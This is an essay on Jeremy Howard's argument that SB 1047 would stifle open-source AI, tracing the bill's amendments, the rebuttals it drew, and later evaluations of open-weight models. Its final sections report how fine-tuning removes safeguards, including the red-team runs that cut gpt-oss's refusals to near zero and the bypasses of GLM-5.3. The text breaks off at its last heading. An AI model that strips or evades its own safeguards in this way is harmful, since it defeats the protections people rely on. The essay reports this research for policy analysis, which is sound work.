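# Jeremy Howard's open-source case against California's SB 1047, and how it held up

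## The bill and Howard's April 2024 submission

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to check whether those models could help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to take precautions if so. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February, the legislature passed it in August and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticized the bill, arguing that it would stifle open-source AI and so make AI less safe.

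Howard made that case on 29 April 2024 in a comment to the bill's authors, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. He is the chief executive of Answer.AI, a research and development lab, and the author of fastai, a widely used software library for training AI models. He also co-wrote *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (ULMFiT), the paper he credits with the training method behind ChatGPT and Gemini. He called the comment a personal submission, not an official statement by Answer.AI.

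An AI model of the kind the bill addressed is a very large mathematical function that takes in numbers, representing a piece of text for instance, and produces other numbers. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in many small steps until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers measure the computation used in training by counting arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A larger count needs more chips running for longer, and on average it yields a more capable model.

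A company can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send in queries, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It can then refuse requests or cut a customer off. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Such a model is called open-weight, though Howard and most others in the debate said "open source". People who download the model can fine-tune it by training it further on new data, usually at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill or remove a restriction that the original developer put in.

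### What the bill required in April 2024

When Howard wrote, the current version of the bill was dated 16 April. Its duties applied to any "covered model", which the California State Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined by two alternative tests. One was whether training had used more than 10^26 operations. According to Wiener, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the largest models up to then had probably used about a tenth of that. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold for its reporting rules.

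A model could also qualify on performance, if its training run was large enough that one could reasonably expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. This clause allowed for gains in efficiency, so a later model that reached the same ability with a tenth of the computing would still be covered. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought the definition was unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks were common. At a hearing on 23 April, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Wiener put the cost of training a covered model at over $100 million, though the April definition contained no dollar figure.

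The danger the bill aimed at was a "hazardous capability". A model had one if it could enable any of four kinds of harm in a way that would be significantly harder without such a model:

- mass casualties from the making or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do $500 million of damage or more;
- damage on the same scale by a model acting on its own, in ways that would be criminal for a human;
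- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The text called these "critical harms". A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring it out.

A developer could avoid most of the duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption". To do so, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications by others. A model could also qualify if it had no greater general capability, and would do worse on every relevant benchmark, than a model that was already exempt or a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Developers could claim the exemption before training, or afterwards based on tests, and had to certify the grounds under penalty of perjury. A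 developer who made a good-faith error before training stayed in compliance by reporting it within 30 days of finishing the training run and ceasing to operate the model until the ordinary duties were met.

A developer without an exemption had obligations that began before training. It had to protect the weights from accidental release and from theft, even by sophisticated attackers, and follow "covered guidance", which included relevant official guidance and industry best practice. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill did not specify whether "a person" meant only the developer or also someone who had downloaded a copy.

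The developer also needed a written safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or else that the safeguards would prevent critical harms. The protocol had to name specific tests, explain how they accounted for fine-tuning by outsiders, and give enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The developer had to run the tests after training. Before any public release, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place against anyone using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. A senior executive had to certify compliance every year, again under penalty of perjury. The developer had to report any safety incident, such as the theft of the weights, within 72 hours.

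These duties stayed with whoever trained the original model. The bill defined a derivative model as any copy of an existing model, modified or not, or any combination of it with other software. It exempted application developers who built on someone else's model. The original developer of an open-weight model therefore had to anticipate what other people might make with it.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would issue guidance, review the annual certifications and levy fees to cover its reasonable costs. The attorney general could sue violators for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A court could also award damages and, if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, order the model's weights deleted.

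Some provisions were meant to help smaller and open-source developers. The division would appoint a committee on open-source AI to advise on incentives, such as tax credits, for developers of open models below the threshold. The bill also included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

FastDemocracy's log of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, lists ten amended versions after its introduction on 7 February 2024. Howard responded to the third. The fourth came on 30 April, the day after he published (California State Senate, *Senate Daily Summary*, 2024). The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. In mid-August, Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty in response to industry advice (Bustamante, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, 2024). The same amendments replaced "reasonable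 assurance" with "reasonable care", according to Tech Policy Press. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

### What Howard argued

Howard called the bill's intent commendable but objected to its means. His central claim was that restricting open-source development would reduce safety. He argued that open development lets a wider range of experts find and fix safety problems, and that it spreads control over AI among many projects, whereas control by a few large companies creates single points of failure. He based both arguments on the claim that nearly all academic AI research, including research on safety and security, builds on open-source software.

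He then listed four ways the bill would harm open source. Under the one he called "dual use", he argued that an AI model is general-purpose software, like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, and that its maker cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. If the law made makers liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could take on the risk. In practice, he concluded, nobody else would be able to make such tools.

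He had three other objections. He thought the definition of a covered model was so broad that it might include many open-source models of minimal risk and might "inadvertently criminalize" the work of well-meaning people. He considered the duties a heavy burden, especially the shutdowns, the reporting and the ambiguity of "covered guidance", and wrote that open-source developers often lack a large corporation's resources for dealing with regulators. He also expected fear of legal trouble to discourage people from working in the open, which would make safety problems harder to spot.

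Howard added three economic objections. The cost of fees, audits and legal advice would keep small businesses and startups out of the market, which would benefit established companies. Researchers who worried about triggering the law by accident would censor themselves or avoid promising lines of work. Talented people would leave California, which could slow AI research across the country because the state matters so much to American technology.

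Howard's main alternative to the bill was to regulate the uses of AI instead of its development, with rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Those who used AI harmfully would be held responsible, and developers could keep building models. He also asked the state to support open-source development, work out best practices and industry standards with companies and universities, and fund AI expertise in government agencies.

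At the end he named the four sections of the bill that troubled him most.

| Section | What it covered in the April text | Howard's concern |
|---|---|---|
| 22602(f) | Definition of a covered model | Too broad; could take in many open-source models |
| 22603(b) | Duties of a developer without an exemption | Too burdensome; could discourage open-source development |
| 22606(a) | The attorney general's power to sue (the penalty amounts are in part (b)) | Civil penalties could chill research and innovation |
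| 11547.6(c)(11) | The Frontier Model Division's power to levy fees | Fees could keep small businesses out |

The submission is short, and most of its claims are about what the bill "could" do. Howard did not estimate the cost of compliance or name any open-source model that the definition would cover. He also did not take a hypothetical developer through the exemption, the protocol and the tests to show where problems would begin.

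### The 2023 essay behind the submission

Howard had set out much of the reasoning at greater length in July 2023, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licensing as a way to enforce them. Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper, helped Howard strengthen the critique.

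Howard's argument there assumed that AI might become the most powerful technology in history. If progress stalled, he thought, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and give the regulated companies some influence, which society could tolerate. He was more worried about what the rules would do if AI did become that powerful. No one can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, he argued, so the only way to satisfy a safety standard is to keep people away from the model itself and offer them a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But people inside the company still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study its internals and use it to build better ones, so the gap between them and everyone else keeps growing.

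Howard argued that others would soon try to close that gap. Organizations with about $100 million could train their own models, and less scrupulous ones could obtain the weights, which are easy to copy, through bribery, blackmail or theft. He also doubted that governments could police training, because the chips that train models are the same ones that run computer games, and volunteers around the world could pool theirs. He argued that real enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers everywhere. He expected that large companies, governments and criminals would end up with the full models and the general public would not. The "Dislightenment" in his title refers to this return to rule by a few, after the Enlightenment had spread education and the vote.

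The distinction between use and development comes from the same essay. Howard wrote that a model by itself only calculates, and that it can do harm only once someone connects it to a system that acts on the world. He wanted the law to treat models like computers and pens, where the person who misuses the tool is liable and the toolmaker generally is not. He allowed an exception for toolmakers who were negligent or had clearly and directly contributed to the harm. He also suggested securing dangerous facilities such as chemical labs, and requiring disclosure from anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

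In the April submission, Howard kept the comparison of AI to general-purpose tools, the preference for regulating use, and the worry about concentrated power. He left out the argument about theft and surveillance, the assumption that AI becomes extremely powerful, and the exception for negligent toolmakers. In two longer essays in June 2024, he recast the distinction between development and use as one between releasing a model's weights and deploying a system that runs them.

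## Whom the bill would have burdened

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, published a set of questions and answers about SB 1047 on 2 May 2024, three days after Howard published his submission. It addressed every objection Mowshowitz had seen that week and answered Howard by name. Mowshowitz supported the bill. He thought most of its critics had misread it, and that Howard's objections together came close to a call for no rules on AI at all. But he also found faults in the drafting and proposed two substantial changes and several small ones. Some later amendments were close to his proposals.

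### Which models counted

Howard thought the bill's definition of a covered model was too broad, but in April 2024 it covered no model that anyone could download. Mowshowitz was certain of that, and he thought it probably covered no closed model either. The nearest candidate was the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which was still in training, and it was unclear whether it would pass 10^26 operations.

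The "similar performance" clause was a bigger problem, because it would cover more models as developers learned to match the 2024 standard with less computing. Mowshowitz granted that by 2027 much smaller models might meet that standard. The duties would then fall on many more companies, and perhaps none of them could honestly claim the limited duty exemption. He still did not think the clause was too broad, because a small model with the abilities of a large one can do the same damage.

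Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Hoover Institution, had already argued with Mowshowitz about scope in February, when the bill was new. Ball's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* (2024) said the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". Mowshowitz replied that it banned no existing open model, and that the only companies with open models that might have to worry were companies like Meta and Mistral. Ball's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* (2024) pointed out that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees. Open models had already caught up with GPT-3.5, and Ball saw no reason they would not catch up with GPT-4.

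Ball corrected himself on one point, saying he should have written "foundation models", meaning the large general models that other people adapt. But he thought the freedom to adapt models was worth little if nobody could lawfully publish new ones. Ball and Howard were right about the growth of the bill's scope, and Mowshowitz had partly conceded the point.

The version of 5 June removed this problem. The bill now covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and its computing cost exceeded $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. Similar performance no longer brought a model under the bill. Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) that the law would now loosen over time instead of tightening. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million to rent, or $110 million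 on Nvidia's older A100 chips. At the lower price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar figure was already the stricter test. If prices halved, a developer could use almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, explained that starting in 2027 regulators could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million floor.

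The same committee removed the limited duty exemption, which had been part of Mowshowitz's answer to Howard. The committee's staff found it confusing to ask developers for a certificate before the model existed, and saw little sense in exempting some models above a threshold that was supposed to mark them as risky. Yet they acknowledged that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". Part of Howard's objection therefore still applied, because the developer of a very large but harmless model would have had duties under the final bill that it could have avoided under the April version. By then, though, the objection applied only to companies able to spend more than $100 million on a single training run or, under the final text, more than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model.

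### Liability for what users do

Howard had argued that liability for misuse would leave general-purpose tools to companies with well-funded legal teams. Mowshowitz called the idea that the bill created broad liability "essentially a hallucination". He wrote that a developer would be liable only for violating the statute, which roughly meant failing to take reasonable precautions. He added that a good-faith attempt to take them would be a complete defense, even after a catastrophe.

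He was right that harm alone did not make a developer liable. The 16 April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have let the attorney general sue a person who was "violating this chapter". But the duties in that chapter were largely about what users might do. For example, developers would have had to put safeguards on a model before releasing it, and the maker of a word processor has no comparable duty. If someone had used the model to attack a power grid, the developer would have had to defend those safeguards in court.

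Mowshowitz overstated the rest. The April text excused good-faith errors only if they concerned the limited duty exemption and were promptly reported. A court could award damages, including punitive damages, in addition to the civil penalty that he called the only consequence. He also suggested that the bill might shield developers from ordinary lawsuits by spelling out what they had to do, but its duties were "cumulative" with those under other law and did not relieve anyone of them.

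This dispute stemmed from a disagreement about how to read legislation. Mowshowitz expected regulators and courts to apply the bill with common sense, and thought critics were imagining the most hostile enforcement possible. Ball preferred to take the bill as written because, in his view, executive agencies had spent two decades stretching existing laws as far as they would go. Courts eventually narrow such laws, he wrote, but the litigation is slow and expensive enough to bankrupt young companies. This supports Howard's remark about legal teams by adding a mechanism that his submission lacked, since a lawsuit could ruin a small developer even if the developer would have won.

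Critics also asked which harms would count. Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, took the FBI's figure of about $12.5 billion in cybercrime losses in 2023 and supposed that 5 percent of cybercriminals used the best open model available. Losses involving the model would then total about $625 million, above the bill's $500 million threshold, even if the model had made none of the crimes worse. Mowshowitz answered that the threshold applied to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to crimes that a model committed autonomously, so scattered fraud would not add up to a critical harm. His reading is the better one, though the catch-all for threats of "comparable severity" left some doubt, and he recommended wording to clarify this.

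He conceded another flaw outright. Whether a capability counted as hazardous depended on how hard the harm would be to cause "without access to a covered model", meaning any covered model. Once businesses use such models for everyday work, criminals will too, and a model might qualify merely because a criminal used it to run payroll. Mowshowitz proposed a comparison with models known to be safe, and the June version of the bill included something close to it. Two weeks later the Assembly privacy committee removed the comparison because it exempted too much. Its staff gave the example of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not cover because the robot's maker could just as easily have used a knife.

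The enrolled bill, the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was narrower than the April version. The model had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a combination of the model with other software if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to do the damage. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed that protocol, and how it compared with developers of similar models.

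These changes addressed Howard's comparison to a calculator, since a developer would no longer have been liable if its model played only an incidental part in a crime. They kept liability for serious misuse, his main concern. The enrolled bill would also have voided any contract shifting this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the model, so an open-source license could not have passed it to people who downloaded the weights. On 21 August, after Wiener's last major concessions, Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* (2024) still objected that liability for crimes by third parties would make it riskier to release powerful models openly.

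### Shutting down copies

Of the burdens Howard listed, mandatory shutdown looked like the worst for open models, because a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The April rule covered copies "within custody, control, or possession of a person", and Mowshowitz took the person to be the developer. He argued that the drafters would have had no reason to mention custody if they had meant every copy in the world. This was a sensible guess at their intent, but the bill defined "person" as any individual, company or group, so read literally the rule also covered copies held by anyone who had downloaded the model. A developer about to publish weights could not have been sure which reading a court would choose.

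The drafters settled the matter by revising the shutdown rule twice. On 5 June they replaced "a person" in the rule with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models obtained under a license open to everyone, rather than one the developer granted at its discretion or negotiated separately. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exclusion was hard to interpret. The Assembly privacy committee acknowledged that the shutdown rule had been a source of "constant consternation" for the open-source community, and simplified it. In the enrolled bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model, and stopping the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Operators of large clusters still had to be able to cut off customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model.

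The amended bill therefore fully met this objection. Mowshowitz, who believed that the April text already spared open models, thought the exception reduced safety. Companies needed a working off switch for models on their own servers, but not for the copies they had given away by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall. He also noted that developers had to keep the weights secure until they had finished training and testing. To his knowledge, every developer of advanced open models already did so.

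### Fees, penalties and perjury

The April text did not set the amount of the fees that worried Howard or exempt small firms from them. Mowshowitz considered such fees standard and was willing to waive them for small businesses. The June amendments gave the Frontier Model Division more powers, including adjusting the computing thresholds. A letter on the DeepLearning.AI website, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, objected that an unelected body could now dictate standards to developers and charge them for its costs.

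In August Wiener removed the division from the bill. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, he was responding to worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The enrolled bill gave no agency the power to levy fees. Developers would have reported to the attorney general, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance. The advisory committee on open-source AI was also removed, leaving the open-source community with one guaranteed seat on the board.

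Howard had also named audits, legal advice and the ambiguity of "covered guidance" as costs. Mowshowitz agreed that the guidance was open-ended and could change, and called this the good objection. The April text required developers to follow the guidance, but the enrolled bill required them only to consider it. The audit rules became stricter. The April text called for outside auditors only "as appropriate", while the enrolled bill required an independent audit every year from 2026 and publication of a redacted report. Neither Howard nor Mowshowitz estimated these costs. Mowshowitz argued that anyone who could afford to train such a model could afford the paperwork, which is hard to dispute after the June amendments.

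The June text capped the penalty at 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one. A newly trained model was covered only if it used more than $100 million of computing. For a model just over that threshold, with no other expense except labor, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a first violation and about $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could have asked for $10 million over a missed report even if nobody had been harmed, although a court could have awarded much less.

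It was less clear in June which costs would count. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* described the new basis as the average market price of the computing, which would stop developers from understating their spending. The committee's analysis two weeks later still referred to the cost of development excluding labor. If the developer had also bought $20 million of data, the basis in the committee's analysis would have raised the maximums to about $12 million and $36 million.

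The enrolled bill based the penalty on computing costs alone, so the figures for this model would again have been about $10 million and $30 million. But the state could now collect them only if the violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. This was a large concession compared with the April text, because a missed report that endangered nobody would no longer have led to this penalty, though Pluribus News reported the change as a clarification. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction. After a disaster, the penalty would have been small compared with the possible damages, which the bill did not cap, since a critical harm could mean losses of $500 million or more.

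The perjury clauses give the best support for Howard's worry that the bill might "inadvertently criminalize" well-meaning developers. Ball claimed that anyone who certified a model as safe and turned out to be wrong risked four years in prison. He doubted that such a prosecution would succeed, because perjury usually requires knowingly making a false statement and a safety certificate is partly a prediction. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* confirms that California prosecutors must show that a person willfully stated something as true while knowing it to be false. An honest mistake would therefore not have been a crime, so Howard was wrong on this point.

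Mowshowitz also argued that perjury cases are rare, with 300 to 400 federal prosecutions a year and nine convictions in California in 2022 for perjury, contempt and intimidation combined. Both figures appear to come from the federal courts, but a case under SB 1047 would have gone through the state courts, so the legal definition of perjury is the stronger reply. The August amendments made the issue moot. Senior executives still had to sign an annual statement of compliance, but no longer under penalty of perjury.

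### Research and talent

The bill's duties fell on whoever trained a covered model, so almost no researcher could have become legally subject to it by accident. After June, a university laboratory would have been covered only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for one training run. Mowshowitz asked what research Howard could have in mind.

But Howard predicted that researchers would censor themselves out of fear, and people can fear a law that does not apply to them. The evidence for this prediction is thin, since Howard did not name any researcher who had dropped a project or was considering it. Mowshowitz showed that the fear would have been mistaken, but not that nobody would feel it. Informed readers disagreed for months about what the shutdown and derivative clauses required, so it is plausible that some researchers without a lawyer would have avoided work they thought the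 bill might cover.

The evidence for a loss of talent is no better. The trade group Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* asserted an exodus in its title, and its expert quotations included Howard's sentence about "undue burdens", which only repeats the prediction. Mowshowitz thought that the bill mattered far less than California's taxes to anyone deciding where to live, and that it would affect only a tiny fraction of developers. He also questioned whether leaving would help. The bill's definitions of "person" and "developer" did not require either to be in California, so a laboratory that moved to Texas might still have had to comply. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody could observe what companies would have done.

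The bill could also have hurt researchers, even those who had no duties under it. Many study open models that large companies train, and would have had no access to Meta's next model, for example, if the bill had led Meta to keep it closed. The Accountable AI newsletter's *SB 1047* criticized opponents who ignored the $100 million floor, but considered it a more serious concern that the bill might discourage companies from releasing open frontier models. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill might in time cap the abilities of open-weight models at some unknown level above GPT-4, while closed models with better safeguards went further. He thought this would happen only if developers could not give reasonable assurance that an open model was safe, and in that case he did not want them to release it.

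## Whether anyone can vouch for a model once its weights are public

Howard believed that no developer could vouch for any open-weight model, and in June 2024 he rebuilt his case against the bill on that belief. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024), dated 17 June, is the main statement of it.

### Release and deployment

Howard began by defining "release" and "deploy", two words that the bill used but never defined. He used "release" to mean handing a model's weights and code to someone else, free or for a price, and "deploy" to mean running a system that uses them, as OpenAI did when it built ChatGPT on GPT-4o. Most large companies deploy their best models without releasing them, so a law about release would mainly burden those who publish weights.

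Howard repeated his point from 2023 that a model can do no harm until someone connects it to the world. But he added that anyone who has the weights can change how the model behaves with little extra training. His example was Dolphin 2.9.2, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 72B. Qwen 2 generated answers claiming that Taiwan had never been a country and that the detention camps in Xinjiang were a lie. Dolphin's makers fine-tuned Qwen 2 for about 0.03 percent of its original training time. The modified model's answers called Taiwan a sovereign state and described the detention of an estimated million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims.

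A developer who tests a model before release has not tested the many versions that other people can make from it. Howard concluded that nobody can show all of them to be safe, and that a law requiring this before release would ban large open-weight models. Senator Wiener had written in an open letter that the drafters had made sure open-source developers could comply. Howard accepted that this was their aim but argued that the bill's text defeated it.

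Model weights do nothing until someone runs them, but that does not settle what the law should regulate. Explosives also do nothing until someone sets them off, and governments still control who may buy them. Howard instead compared models to pens, printing presses and encryption. Which comparison fits depends on how much a particular model would help someone do serious damage.

His claim about fine-tuning has held up well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

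Howard proposed regulating deployed systems rather than the release of models. A "covered system" would be one whose models, including merged and fine-tuned ones, had together used more computing than the threshold. The law would address how the system behaved in practice, where testing, human oversight and automatic checks on inputs and outputs are possible. It would also cover systems that a company ran only internally.

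Howard's proposal would have moved the burden onto startups that built applications on someone else's model, a consequence he did not discuss. The bill exempted these startups, but under his proposal they would have been running covered systems whenever the model was large enough.

Rules for systems would also have left out anyone who meant harm. Howard (2024) conceded this on 19 June in *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047*, writing that such rules would prevent accidents by people trying to do the right thing but would not "stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm with the model". He thought society had to either keep large models inside big technology companies or give everyone access, including people with bad intentions. But the bill centered on weapons and attacks on infrastructure, which are deliberate harms, so his remedy would have given up much of what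 the bill was for.

### Whether the bill reached base models

In the June essays, Howard also argued that the bill as drafted covered almost no large models. Developers first train a "base model" to predict missing words, then fine-tune it for a purpose such as answering questions. According to Howard, the first step takes more than 99 percent of the computing. The bill defined an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model fell outside this definition because it only predicts words. He thought fine-tuned versions would also be exempt, because their additional training was far below the threshold.

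Two days later, Howard reported that the Assembly's privacy committee had told him the wording came from AB 2885, a separate bill meant to give several California laws one definition of artificial intelligence. That definition combined earlier ones from the United States and abroad, all of which described systems. Howard took this as confirmation that SB 1047 should regulate systems as well.

The discovery explains the odd wording, but it does not show that the bill excluded base models. The definition depends on what a model's outputs can influence, and a base model can complete a computer program as well as a sentence. If nearly all the computing goes into base models, the bill's computing threshold would have covered almost nothing under Howard's reading, and courts are reluctant to interpret a law that way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection apparently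 did not share his reading. Its amendments of 18 June brought the definition closer to the wording of AB 2885 but kept the word "model", and its staff described the bill as binding anyone who trained a model with more than $100 million of computing.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the April submission, where Howard said the definition was so broad that it might cover many open-source models of minimal risk. In June he said it covered almost none, and he did not explain the change. The most charitable reading is that he was posing a dilemma. If the definition missed base models, the law would do very little, and if the legislature corrected it, the law would become a ban. He warned lawmakers against that correction. Only the claim about a ban matters much, since the definition would have been easy to fix.

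### How much fine-tuning the developer had to answer for

The April text did not limit how far someone could modify a model before the original developer stopped being responsible. Mowshowitz pointed out in May that a company could take an open model and spend ten times the original computing on further training, and the first developer would still be responsible. He proposed shifting responsibility once the extra training passed 25 percent of the original computing or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. The June version of the bill used 25 percent, and then the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. That is 30 percent of the original computing for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but 3 percent for one trained with 10^27.

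If fine-tuning Dolphin took 0.03 percent of the original model's training operations, as well as 0.03 percent of its training time, fine-tuning a 10^26-operation model the same way would take 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. At Jack Clark's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, that would cost about $21,000. The original developer would have remained responsible for modifications costing up to about $21 million.

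The committee's staff had the same worry. They noted that developers would have to guarantee a model's safety through fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing as its original training, and wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures, which the staff treated with caution, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words and parts of words). OpenAI said that its models began to change their behavior after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the leaked figure.

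These figures support Howard, though less strongly than they seem to. A few hundred thousand tokens can change a model's tone or make it stop refusing requests, but neither Howard nor the committee had evidence on how much training it takes to teach a model to design a weapon its original training didn't cover. The committee responded by letting regulators adjust this threshold too as evidence came in.

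Anyone who passed the threshold became a developer with the full set of duties, so lowering it to 3 × 10^22 operations would have imposed those duties on hobbyists and small firms that fine-tuned a very large model. Mowshowitz thought that responsibility should fall on whoever bore most of the expense. He argued that if a cheap modification makes a model dangerous, the original developer has done most of the work of making it dangerous.

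### From "no guarantee" to "no release"

Mowshowitz agreed with Howard that safeguards on open weights do not last. He advised developers to assume that a malicious user would first remove them, and not to rely on the model refusing requests. But he drew the opposite conclusion, that the law should not let anyone release a highly capable model that others could make dangerous at trivial cost.

A supporter of the bill, writing on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, read it more narrowly, as a de facto ban on publishing models with hazardous capabilities. He thought this was a reasonable trade-off because nobody can reverse a release. A developer could still publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if proper tests found no such capabilities. He expected the next generation of models to pass, and said he would oppose the bill if regulators did not accept good test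 evidence. He also wanted a higher bar for what counted as hazardous, because he thought banning open models that posed no substantial risk would probably be a mistake.

Howard's argument fails on this point because he wrote as if the bill required proof that a model could not cause harm. The bill covered only critical harms, and its standard in June was "reasonable assurance", an auditing term that means high confidence short of certainty. The August standard, "reasonable care", depended on whether the developer took sensible precautions, not on how confident it could be about the result. A developer could have met either standard by showing that its model was too weak to enable a critical harm, even after a determined attacker had modified it.

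OpenAI later did roughly this with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, assuming a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. They cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities, as Howard would have predicted. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer, while its cybersecurity scores barely changed.

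Even so, the modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it never beat o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached that level either.

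OpenAI judged its own model against its own threshold, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons they might have underestimated the model, such as small training sets and simple tools. Their attacker also had a smaller budget than the roughly $21 million of fine-tuning for which SB 1047 could have held a developer responsible. But the exercise shows that a developer can gather real evidence about a model's modified forms before publishing it, which Howard's argument implied was impossible.

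Howard also wrote that developers can install safeguards in a system but not in a model. Research on training data suggests this is only partly true. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents on dual-use biology from the training data of several small models, so the models never learned the material. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on that material, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could withstand. The filtering did not measurably reduce their ability in other subjects.

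Those 300 million tokens were about 0.05 percent of the original training data, somewhat more than Dolphin's share. SB 1047's limit for a model trained with 10^26 operations was 30 percent, about 550 times as much, and nobody knows whether the protection would survive that much fine-tuning. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. None of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model.

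As open models become more capable, fewer developers will be able to argue that theirs are too weak to matter. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai helped to write, recommends judging a model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could make of it. Under the framework, a developer should publish the full weights only if the risk would stay acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, and should suspend the release if the model crosses a defined red line. Z.ai was therefore helping to propose rules for its own industry that resemble what SB 1047 would have required.

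Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows how hard the test is to apply. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws and the company wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. It released the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release.

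A month after the weights came out, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, whose closed models compete with Z.ai's, but their result fits what government testers have found with other open models. The delay gave outside security partners time to examine GLM-5.3, but it didn't produce safeguards that were hard to get around.

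### Whether restricting open weights would reduce safety

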